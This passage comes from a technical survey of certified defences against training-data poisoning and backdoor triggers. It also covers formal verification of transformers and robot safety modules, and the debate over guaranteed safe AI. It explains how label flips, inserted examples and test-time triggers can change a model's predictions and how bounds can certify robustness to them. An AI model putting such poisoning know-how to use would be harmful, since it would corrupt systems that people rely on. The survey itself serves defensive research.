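Suppose 50 models vote 30 to 20. Five changes to the training data can tie the vote at 25 each. Ties go to the class listed first, so the prediction withstands all five changes if that class is the current winner, but only four if it is the runner-up. Editing an example counts as removing it and adding another, which can affect two models, so a guarantee against five changes covers only two edited examples.

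If the attacker can change only labels, the training images are trustworthy, so all the models can use features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images. Each model needs only the labels in its own group. Levine and Feizi also assign images to groups without looking at their labels, so a flipped label affects only one model. In the table, the budget is the largest number of changes at which the method still certifies the correct class for half of the test images.

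| Training data | Tampering | Models | Accuracy | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), 60,000 images | Added or removed images | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Digits (MNIST) | Flipped labels | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | Added or removed images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added or removed images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flipped labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
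| Traffic signs (GTSRB), 39,209 images | Added or removed images | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Flipped labels | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |

An earlier method, which applies randomised smoothing to the labels, certified fewer than 200 flips on MNIST and 175 on CIFAR-10 by the same measure.

On CIFAR-10, the budget depends heavily on whether the images are trusted. If images can be added or removed, it is nine out of 50,000. More models would allow a larger lead, but each would learn from fewer images. A single model classifies 56% of test images correctly when there are 50 models but only 35% when there are 250, and the budget is also smaller with 250.

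*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning (2022)* gives a reason to think that no method can do much better than partition and vote in general. The conjecture is that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to classify an input correctly, then the number of poisoned examples that a dataset of N examples can withstand is at most proportional to N/n. Splitting the data into groups of about n examples gives about N/n voters. If the conjecture is true, partition and vote therefore comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn from as few examples as possible.

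### Bounding every weight that training could reach

Partition and vote requires the owner to train, store and run many models. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, instead analyse the training of a single network. Their method, abstract gradient training, keeps a lower and an upper bound on every weight while training runs:

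1. Start with both bounds equal to the weight's known initial value.
2. For each example in the next batch, bound the network's outputs over all weights within the current bounds. Then work backwards through the layers to bound the gradient, which determines how the example changes each weight.
3. Bound the average gradient of the batch, assuming that the attacker has tampered with the n examples that matter most.
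4. Update the bounds on each weight. The new lower bound is the old one minus the learning rate times the upper bound on the gradient, and the new upper bound uses the lower bound on the gradient.
5. After the last batch, bound the outputs for a test input over all remaining weights. If the same class always has the highest score, certify the prediction.

The proof assumes that the initial weights, data order and settings such as the learning rate stay the same. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, training must also clip each entry of each example's gradient to a fixed range, because otherwise one example could move a weight by any amount.

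The bounds are correct but can quickly become very loose. Consider a model with a single weight w, which it also outputs as its prediction. It has ten training examples, all with label 1, and the attacker may change one label to 0. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.25, each step moves w halfway towards the average label, which is 1 or 0.9. Starting from w = 0, the two possible training runs end at most 0.1 apart. Interval bounds give a very different picture:

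| Training steps | Gap between the two possible weights | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.097 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 5.67 |

In actual training, a larger w has a larger gradient, so each step reduces it more and brings the two runs closer together. Interval arithmetic ignores this connection and combines the smallest w with the gradient at the largest w, so the interval grows by more than half at every step.

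Larger networks add other sources of error. The method picks the n worst examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker must choose one set for all weights. It also allows n tampered examples in every batch, even if the stated budget is n for the whole dataset. Useful guarantees therefore often need large batches and few passes through the data. The guarantees are weaker for problems with many classes because the bounds on the usual loss function are loose.

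On MNIST with flipped labels, abstract gradient training certified more images than randomised smoothing only when few labels were flipped, and it never certified more than partition and vote. However, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) report in *Abstract Gradient Training* that it is much faster, taking a few seconds compared with about 20 hours to train 3,000 models for partition and vote.

The method is better suited to fine-tuning, where only the last layers change. One experiment in the 2024 study fine-tuned the final layer of a classifier that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. Each batch of 6,000 scans contained 3,000 from a rare disease class, any of which the attacker might have mislabelled. With up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

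### Why unknown weights make a harder problem

Solving the bounding problem exactly removes the looseness but takes much longer. The 2025 study tested this on a classifier with ten weights, 128 training points and 14 training steps, where the attacker could flip one label. Interval bounds took 2.2 seconds, and the widths of the ten intervals added up to 339.7. An exact solver took 54 minutes and reduced the total to 15.3. The problem was small enough to solve by retraining the classifier with each of the 128 possible flips, and doing so confirmed that each exact bound is reached by at least one flip.

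When a verifier checks a finished network, the weights are constants, so a weighted sum such as 3h₁ − 2h₂ is linear in the unknown neuron values. When the weights are unknown too, the sum becomes w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, and the standard MILP encoding no longer applies because each term multiplies two unknowns. A solver can enclose each product between linear bounds, but these are loose. For example, if w and h both lie between 0 and 1, the usual bounds allow wh to be anything from 0 to ½ at w = h = ½, where its true value is ¼.

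Wurm proves that the complexity of verification changes when each weight can vary within its own interval. Deciding whether some choice of weights makes the network violate a specification is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ∃ℝ contains NP and is probably larger. The opposite question, whether every choice of weights is safe, is ∀ℝ-complete for ReLU networks with shared weights, in which several connections use the same unknown number.

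The usual argument for membership in NP relies on fixed weights, for which a linear programme that has a solution always has one made of fractions of limited length. The argument fails when the weights can vary. Suppose an input of 1 passes through two neurons in a row that both multiply by the same weight w, so that the output is w². If w lies between 1 and 2, the output equals 2 only when w = √2, which cannot be written as a fraction.

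Wurm's hardness result for finding a violation holds even without ReLU, when every neuron outputs its weighted sum unchanged, although such a network is easy to check when its weights are fixed. Narrow intervals don't help in the worst case either, because the problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even if their width shrinks like any fixed power of 1/N as the problem size N grows.

The same problem arises when radiation or an attack flips bits in memory, or when analogue hardware stores weights imprecisely. As with other hardness results, typical cases may be much easier. Step 5 of abstract gradient training accepts loose bounds instead of solving the problem exactly, so it can run quickly but may fail to certify a prediction that is safe.

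### Exact certificates against flipped labels

The unknown weights disappear from the problem in a special case. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, a fixed table of numbers called the neural tangent kernel describes its training exactly. The entry Q(i, j) measures how strongly a small training step on example i affects the output for example j, and it depends on the inputs and the architecture but not on the labels.

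Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, used this to produce the first exact certificate against poisoning for neural networks. With a suitable loss, an infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a classifier whose prediction for a test input t is the sign of:

y₁α₁Q(t, 1) + y₂α₂Q(t, 2) + … + yₘαₘQ(t, m)

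Here yᵢ is the label of training example i, either −1 or 1, and training determines the numbers αᵢ, each between 0 and a constant C. The certificate comes from four steps:

1. Compute all the kernel entries. Flipping labels cannot change them, so they are constants.
2. Treat the labels as unknowns, at most r of which may differ from the given ones.
3. Add the conditions that the αᵢ must meet to be the result of training on those labels. The training problem is convex, so these conditions describe its solutions exactly, without following the individual training steps.
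4. Ask a solver for the labels that push the prediction furthest towards the other class. If its sign cannot change, the prediction is certified.

The problem still contains products such as yᵢαᵢ, but yᵢ can only be −1 or 1, so linear constraints can express each product exactly. The result is a MILP with three binary variables per labelled example. Solving it can take exponential time, which limits the method to a few hundred labels.

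Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore tested the method on graphs, where networks often have to learn from only a few labelled nodes. One task was to sort scientific papers into two subjects, using the citations between them and 20 labelled papers. With one flipped label, the certified accuracy was 79.1% for the most robust graph network and 22.7% for a network that ignored the citations. With four flips, the method certified no prediction for any of the networks.

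These figures are for an attacker who can choose different flips for each test paper. A real attacker has to choose one set of flips before training, so a second version of the certificate checks 50 test papers together against the same set. For each of the graph networks highlighted in the comparison, it guaranteed that more than 40% of predictions would stay the same after four flips.

The certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks. If a real network's narrowest layer has w neurons, its output very likely differs from the infinitely wide network's by an amount at most proportional to ln w/√w. This bound goes to zero as w grows, but the owner of a particular network can't determine from the rate alone whether it is wide enough.

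### Faster certificates and fewer voters

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) made the exact method fast enough for ordinary image datasets. It proved that if C is small enough, every αᵢ equals C whatever the labels are. The prediction then depends only on the sum of the terms yᵢQ(t, i), so the best attack flips the labels that contribute most to the sum.

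For example, suppose the contributions of five training examples are 3, 3, 2, 1 and −1, which add up to 8. Flipping the first label turns 3 into −3 and lowers the sum to 2. Flipping the second as well lowers it to −4 and changes the predicted class. The prediction withstands any single flip, but two flips can change it. Finding the number of flips a prediction can withstand takes little more than sorting the contributions.

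On CIFAR-10, a single model still had some certified accuracy with 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set, whereas a vote among 1,000 models can never certify more than 500 flips. But the single model was a very simple neural network, with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, so it computed a linear function of image features that another network had learned without labels. The result is exact for the infinitely wide version of this classifier and assumes that the images behind the features are clean. It doesn't certify the training of an ordinary deep network from raw images.

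Mohgaonkar and colleagues also used such certificates to improve partition and vote, which assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a model's vote. Suppose that in the 30-to-20 vote there are only two classes, the winner also wins ties, and each of its 30 models needs at least 40 flips in its own group to change its vote. The attacker has to change six votes, which takes at least 240 flips, so the prediction withstands 239 flips instead of the five that partition and vote alone would certify. With more classes and different numbers for each model, finding the attack with the fewest flips becomes a version of the knapsack problem solvable in polynomial time.

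Using more models then no longer increases robustness. For one strongly regularised type of model on CIFAR-10, the median number of certified flips fell from 219 with 10 groups to 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it fell from 356 with 12 groups to 82 with 1,200. In several experiments, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than any vote among models of the same type.

These medians are below the 392 flips that Levine and Feizi certified on CIFAR-10 using features from the same pretrained network. Their measure was also stricter, because it counted all test images rather than only those classified correctly. The 2026 results show that a robust type of model may not need thousands of groups, but their medians don't improve on the older ensemble's.

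The improved vote also works with finite networks if another method supplies the number of flips each model withstands. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried this with abstract gradient training on linear networks. The improved vote certified far more CIFAR-10 predictions than the ordinary vote, but they tested only small numbers of groups because the bounds took so long to compute.

### Barrier certificates

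*Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) uses a tool from control theory, treating training as a dynamical system whose state is the network's current weights and whose input is the training data. A final state is unsafe if tampering has lowered the network's test accuracy by more than a chosen amount.

A barrier certificate is a function of the state that separates the safe starting point from all unsafe states. For example, it might be negative at the start and positive in every unsafe state. If no training step can carry it from negative to positive, training can never reach an unsafe state. Nobody knows how to write down such a function for a large network, so Taheri and colleagues learn one from examples:

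1. Train the network many times on datasets with different amounts of tampering.
2. Label the final weights of each run as safe or unsafe by measuring test accuracy.
3. Train a second neural network to act as the barrier function.
4. Use the sampled runs to limit, with a stated confidence, the probability that a new run violates the barrier conditions. This gives the largest amount of tampering that the method can certify.

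The method covers limited changes to the training images that leave their labels unchanged. It doesn't depend on the network's architecture or require knowing how many images the attacker changed. It certified robustness to nonzero amounts of this tampering on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs.

An exact barrier function would exclude every unsafe run, but one learned from sampled runs does so only with a stated probability. Because this guarantee depends on random sampling, it gives little assurance against an attacker, who doesn't choose a dataset at random.

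The method protects average accuracy rather than individual predictions, so an attack could make the network misclassify one particular face while leaving the test accuracy almost unchanged. The method also requires many complete training runs, which would take a great deal of computation for a large model.

### Triggers added at test time

A training-data certificate for the original input doesn't automatically cover a trigger that the attacker later adds to it.

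Partition and vote certifies each input as it arrives. If someone submits an image with a trigger and the vote has a large enough lead, models trained on clean data would have chosen the same class, so tampering within the budget did not cause the response. But the owner cannot run the vote in advance on every possible trigger. A trigger might also work without any tampering, as it does in some networks trained on clean data.

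The exact certificates against flipped labels don't cover triggers because they treat the kernel entries Q(t, i) as constants, and changing the test input t changes all of them. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks (2024)* uses the same kernel to certify wide graph networks against changes to node features, including triggers at test time. Its MILP isn't exact, so it may fail to certify a robust prediction.

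Barrier certificates can include limited changes to the test images by measuring accuracy on those changed images, but the guarantee remains probabilistic.

Abstract gradient training covers triggers by putting an interval around the test input as well. Its last step bounds the outputs over all reachable weights and all permitted changes to the test image together. For the retinal scans, changes of 0.009 per pixel brought certified accuracy below 50% even with no tampering in training, so much of the drop came from the changes to the test images. This guarantee is harder to obtain than a trigger-free certificate because it allows a different change for every image.

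## What can be certified about language models

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs again. Its calculations are harder to bound than those of a ReLU network. Also, most of the properties people want to check in its text have no mathematical definition, so a faster verifier could not certify them.

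### Why attention is hard to bound

Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers let each token draw on information from the others. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. To score a pair of tokens, it multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values.

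Bollig gives an example that finds the largest of several numbers by using each number as both its score and its value. For 1 and 3, softmax gives weights of about 0.12 and 0.88, so the output is 2.76. Bollig's version puts all the weight on the highest score and returns exactly 3.

In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input, so each score contains products of two unknowns, as when analyzing training with unknown weights. The weighted average then multiplies unknown attention weights by unknown values.

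Suppose one entry q of a query and one entry k of a key both lie between 0 and 1. Then qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.2, the product is 0.18, so the second bound, 0.2, is much tighter than the first, 0.9. If the values are swapped, the first bound is tighter. The smaller of the two is always the better bound, but it is not linear, so a verifier cannot easily pass it on to the next layer. An earlier method by Shi and colleagues always used the same one of the two bounds.

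Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, noticed that the smaller bound equals q − ReLU(q − k). Verifiers already have good linear bounds for ReLU. Replacing ReLU(q − k) by its lower line α(q − k) gives:

qk ≤ (1 − α)q + αk,  with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

Setting α = 0 gives the older bound. The verifier can set each α to 0 or 1 by a simple rule or improve it by gradient steps, as with the free slopes in ordinary ReLU networks. The same construction works for any ranges of q and k, and for lower bounds.

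Liu and colleagues tested this on ten transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight of the models had one to six layers, and the other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. For each of 1,400 tasks, they looked for the largest change to one word's vector that the verifier could prove harmless. With one layer, the new bounds made little difference. With six layers, the rule certified changes up to 1.8 times as large as the older method did, and optimised slopes up to 3.6 times as large. For TinyBERT, the gain was up to about 2.7 times. These are the average times per task on film reviews:

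| Model | Older bound | Slopes chosen by a rule | Optimised slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT, 4 layers | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

These models are small, and the eight standard ones use a simplified normalisation step. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have two or three layers, while the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has twelve.

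Softmax causes a further loss of precision if a verifier bounds each attention weight separately, because those bounds leave out the constraint that the weights add up to 1. Suppose a token divides its attention among three words, giving the first 45% to 70%, the second 20% to 45%, and the third 20% to 40%. These ranges alone allow the first two words to tie at 45%. But the first word gets at least 45% and the third at least 20%, so the second can get at most 35%, and the first always gets the most attention. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds this constraint on the total into its bounds.

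### Too many sequences to check

Running the model on every possible input would avoid the need to bound attention, but there are too many inputs to try. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model must try every sequence in the worst case. A practical proof therefore needs a compact description of the allowed prompts, such as a grammar, and a way to reason about all of them together.

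*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, by Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), cites proofs that verifying transformers is undecidable when inputs can have any length, meaning that no algorithm can always give the right answer in finite time. A deployed model accepts only a limited number of tokens, so an exhaustive search would eventually finish, but there are too many possible sequences for this to be practical.

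A certificate about the next token covers only one step of an answer. Each token the model generates becomes part of its next input, so a proof about a whole answer must cover every possible continuation, much as a proof about a controller must cover every state it can reach. To rule out a hidden trigger phrase, a proof would also have to cover every possible phrase.

### Sentences and boxes

Even a perfect verifier needs an exact specification of the property to check. "Every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket" can be specified exactly, but nobody has a formula that defines which texts are harmful or deceptive. Whether a statement is deceptive can depend on what the speaker knows and what the listener will conclude, and neither is in the text. A developer could train a classifier to detect harmful text and prove that a model never produces anything the classifier flags, but the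 model could still produce harmful text that the classifier misses.

The safeNLP benchmark, which Marco Casadio and three co-proposers contributed to the competition, shows what verifiers can do with language today. It contains two classifiers. One recognises when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human, and the other concerns medical questions. The designers chose the chatbot task partly because European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks. Ladner and colleagues describe how the queries are made:

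1. Take a sentence that the classifier should recognise.
2. Generate variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words, and by asking a language model to rephrase the sentence.
3. Use a separate network, Sentence-BERT, to turn each variant into a vector, called its embedding. In the benchmark, this vector has 30 numbers.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains all these vectors.
5. Ask whether the classifier gives the right answer at every point in the box.

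The verifier examines only the classifier, which has 128 hidden ReLU neurons and about 4,200 parameters. It doesn't examine Sentence-BERT or the chatbot.

A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, but at most 60 variants determine its sides, so most of the box may correspond to no sentence. In two dimensions, for example, the smallest box around paraphrases with the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (0, 1), which might be meaningless or might belong to a sentence with a different meaning. A paraphrase that nobody generated may also lie outside the box, in which case the certificate does not cover it. Researchers call this mismatch between texts and regions of vectors the embedding gap.

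The competition winner found violations for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a violating point may not correspond to any sentence a user could type. A proof holds for every point in the box, but the box may not contain the wording a real user chooses. Even if the box contained every paraphrase, the proof would show only that the classifier recognises the question, and the chatbot could still answer it falsely.

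The robustness results for larger transformers have the same problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around a word's vector may contain few meaningful words, and they suggest combining their verifier with boxes like those in safeNLP. Agarwal and colleagues raise a similar objection to limiting how quickly a language model's output can change. Such a limit is defined by distances between vectors rather than differences between strings, and it also weakens the sharp attention that transformers need for many tasks.

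### Proofs based on how a model works

Researchers can avoid the embedding gap by choosing a task in which every input is a short sequence from a small vocabulary. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using transformers with a single attention layer whose task is to output the largest number in a short list. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, there are about 16.8 million inputs, so running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy.

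They looked for shorter proofs based on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithm a network has learned. These models give most of their attention to the largest number and then copy it to the output, much as in Bollig's example. A proof can bound how much attention the largest number receives and how reliably it is copied, then combine the two bounds into a guaranteed minimum accuracy without checking each list separately.

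Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty was that trained weights contain many small irregularities that fit no simple explanation. A short proof has to allow for the worst-case error from each one, and these errors add up. Larger models have more layers where this can happen, and nobody has a complete explanation of how a large language model works.

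Later work has applied related ideas to GPT-2, but with much narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check explanations of individual mechanisms. At the scale of GPT-2, the only behaviour it verifies is closing a quotation with the right mark, for a declared set of prompts and candidate tokens. The proof applies to a specially constructed version of the model, and the verified mechanism is not the one that GPT-2 originally learned. The paper also reports a counterexample outside the declared prompts.

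Zhang and colleagues certified which tokens some attention heads in the original GPT-2 attend to most. Earlier research had identified two heads in the first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, that detect repeated names. For 60 sentences with a repeated name, they allowed every entry of every token's vector to change by up to ε and tried to prove that the token each head attends to most stays the same.

| Head | Expected target in the original sentence | Certified, ε = 0.0005 | Certified, ε = 0.001 | Certified, ε = 0.002 |
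|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | Fails |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

Two heads that researchers had put in the same category differ greatly in stability, which might matter to someone deciding what to remove from a network. But an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the change needed to replace a token with its nearest neighbour, so the certificates cover only tiny numerical changes to one sentence and not any other sentence.

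The results for deeper layers are also weaker than proofs. The method replaces a stack of layers with a linear approximation and adds a margin for the error. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for a guaranteed margin, but to get tighter results they estimated the margin by sampling and multiplied the estimate by 1.5 or 2. Attacks on 450 combinations of input and ε found no counterexample, which supports the estimate but doesn't prove it. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks found no violation in 90.9%. Each input took about 45 minutes.

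### Translating models into automata and programs

One could translate a transformer into something that existing tools can analyse, rather than verifying it directly. Agarwal and colleagues propose weighted automata, which have finitely many states and a numerical weight on each transition. An automaton scores a string by multiplying the weights along each path the string can take and adding up the results. Algorithms exist for comparing two such automata and checking their properties.

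Their translation covers a decoder with one attention layer. Attention at the last token divides one sum by another:

output = Σ vᵢe^(q·kᵢ) / Σ e^(q·kᵢ)

A program can compute exactly the same output by reading the tokens one at a time and keeping a running total for each sum. But the query q belongs to the last token, so the program must either be given that token in advance or keep separate totals for each possible last token. In a deeper transformer, the keys and values also depend on earlier context, which makes the translation harder.

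The second step approximates this program by an automaton. It fills a table with the model's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to some length, then looks for a small number of patterns that explain the table. The number of sequences is still an obstacle, because with GPT-2's vocabulary, a maximum length of two tokens would give more than 2.5 billion rows. Anything proved about the automaton applies to the transformer only within the approximation error.

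Agarwal and colleagues also describe a statistical test that uses only samples of a model's text to decide whether some automaton produces nearly the same distribution. The test could therefore be applied to a model whose weights are secret. But two distributions can be close overall and still differ completely on a rare prompt, which may be the one that matters for safety.

Jiang and colleagues start from programs written in C-RASP, a small language designed to express what transformers can learn. A C-RASP program for balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets so far. It accepts a string if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the two totals are equal at the end.

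Their system learns such programs from 1,000 labelled strings by making random edits and mostly keeping those that help. It then translates them for Kind 2, a tool that uses SMT solvers to prove properties of programs that process endless streams of data. The proofs cover strings of every length, which is a large advantage over testing. For balanced brackets, a program learned from examples alone scored 99.5% on new strings, so it still got some wrong.

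In one application, the system searched for a simpler program equivalent to a given one. Whenever a candidate differed from the original, Kind 2 found a string that showed the difference, and the search continued with that string as a new example. For 15 of 18 small formal languages, this produced a simpler program that was proved equivalent, within five minutes each. C-RASP cannot express some properties, such as whether a string contains an even number of a's.

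Jiang and colleagues learn these programs directly from examples, not from a trained transformer, and know of no way to extract a C-RASP program from an existing model. A proof about one of these programs therefore doesn't certify a transformer that learned the same task.

### A small verified module on a large model

A designer can leave the large model unverified and put a small network between it and the outside world. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, did this for robots that follow instructions. The large model processes images and language and passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a safety module with two layers of 32 neurons. The module also receives measurements such as the robot's position or its distance from obstacles, and chooses the action.

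The specification concerns only these measurements. For example, the module must not choose "forward" when an obstacle is close ahead. The verifier checks this for every possible list of numbers from the large model, so the result holds however poorly the model's output reflects its instructions.

The verifier divides the module's inputs into regions that it certifies and regions that it can't. While the robot runs, a separate program called a shield checks actions in the uncertified regions and replaces unsafe ones. The simulations gave these results:

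| Task | Certified share of inputs | Verification time | Success without and with shield | Violations without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 23 s | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 25 min | 73.1% and 71.3% | 1.3% and 0% |
| Indoor, existing robot model | 91.2% | 45 min | 80.1% and 68.2% | 2.7% and 0% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 55 min | 89.6% and 87.2% | 1.6% and 0% |

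On a physical robot, the shield reduced the collision rate from 27.8% to zero over 18 runs and left the success rate at 61.1%. Zero collisions in 18 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

The certificate is probabilistic. In most of the simulations, Corsi and colleagues set the verifier so that, with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. This doesn't limit how much time a robot spends in the unsafe part, and a robot that spent most of its time there could violate the specification often.

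This design can work with very large models because the proof does not depend on their size, but it only works for requirements that the module can check from its own measurements. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass cup that a robot should not leave near the edge of a table. The system would have to rely on the large model again to recognise the cup and the danger. A language model that can act only through a narrow interface, such as one for making payments, could have a verified spending limit in the same way, but the limit would not cover what the model writes to people.

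### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending such guarantees to powerful AI systems in general. The approach needs a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The quadrotor proof described earlier has all three on a small scale, with a learned model of flight as the world model, a stability condition as the specification, and α,β-CROWN as the verifier.

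Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as those symbols describe it accurately. The dangers that concern people most, such as an AI helping to create a new disease, involve human bodies and societies, which nobody can model in enough detail or measure accurately enough in their current state for such a proof. Dickson also argues that for a proof about a physical device to remain valid, someone has to keep checking that the device still matches its description.

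A world model can allow for every outcome that might occur rather than predict exactly what will happen, just as a relaxation contains every output a network can produce. An engineer can prove that an aircraft stays stable in any wind up to a stated speed without predicting the wind. This approach works well for aircraft but is less convincing for language, because a model loose enough to include every way people might react to a text would allow almost anything, and the verifier could prove very little.

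Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose an AI system that does not pursue goals of its own but estimates how likely each of many theories about the world is. It could then estimate the probability that another system's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. This avoids relying on a single world model, but it produces an estimate instead of a proof. The estimate also depends on whether the system includes the right theories and whether its concept of "harm" matches people's.

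The 2026 robot experiments by Corsi and colleagues show that useful guarantees are possible without a model of the whole world if the requirement concerns something sensors can measure. Dickson's concern about the physical world still applies, because the guarantees assume that the sensors are accurate.

The effort needed to write proofs has changed most since 2024. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and it fills 17 million lines of Lean. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A shortage of experts who can write long formal proofs is therefore a much weaker objection to guaranteed safe AI than it was.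 People don't need to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, since a separate program checks every step.

This does not answer Dickson's argument that even very advanced AI would not remove the need for accurate models and measurements. The worst-case limits on verification also remain, since some true properties of networks probably have no short proof for any AI to find.

Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved but exactly stated, "This model never deceives its users" has no exact statement to prove. An AI could propose one, but people would have to decide whether it expressed what they meant, and experts got this wrong even for a simple property of ACAS Xu. Making proofs easier to produce is most useful where the requirement is already exact, as in the ordinary software around a language model. For example, a proof that a program blocks every network connection except those on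 a fixed list requires no definition of harm.
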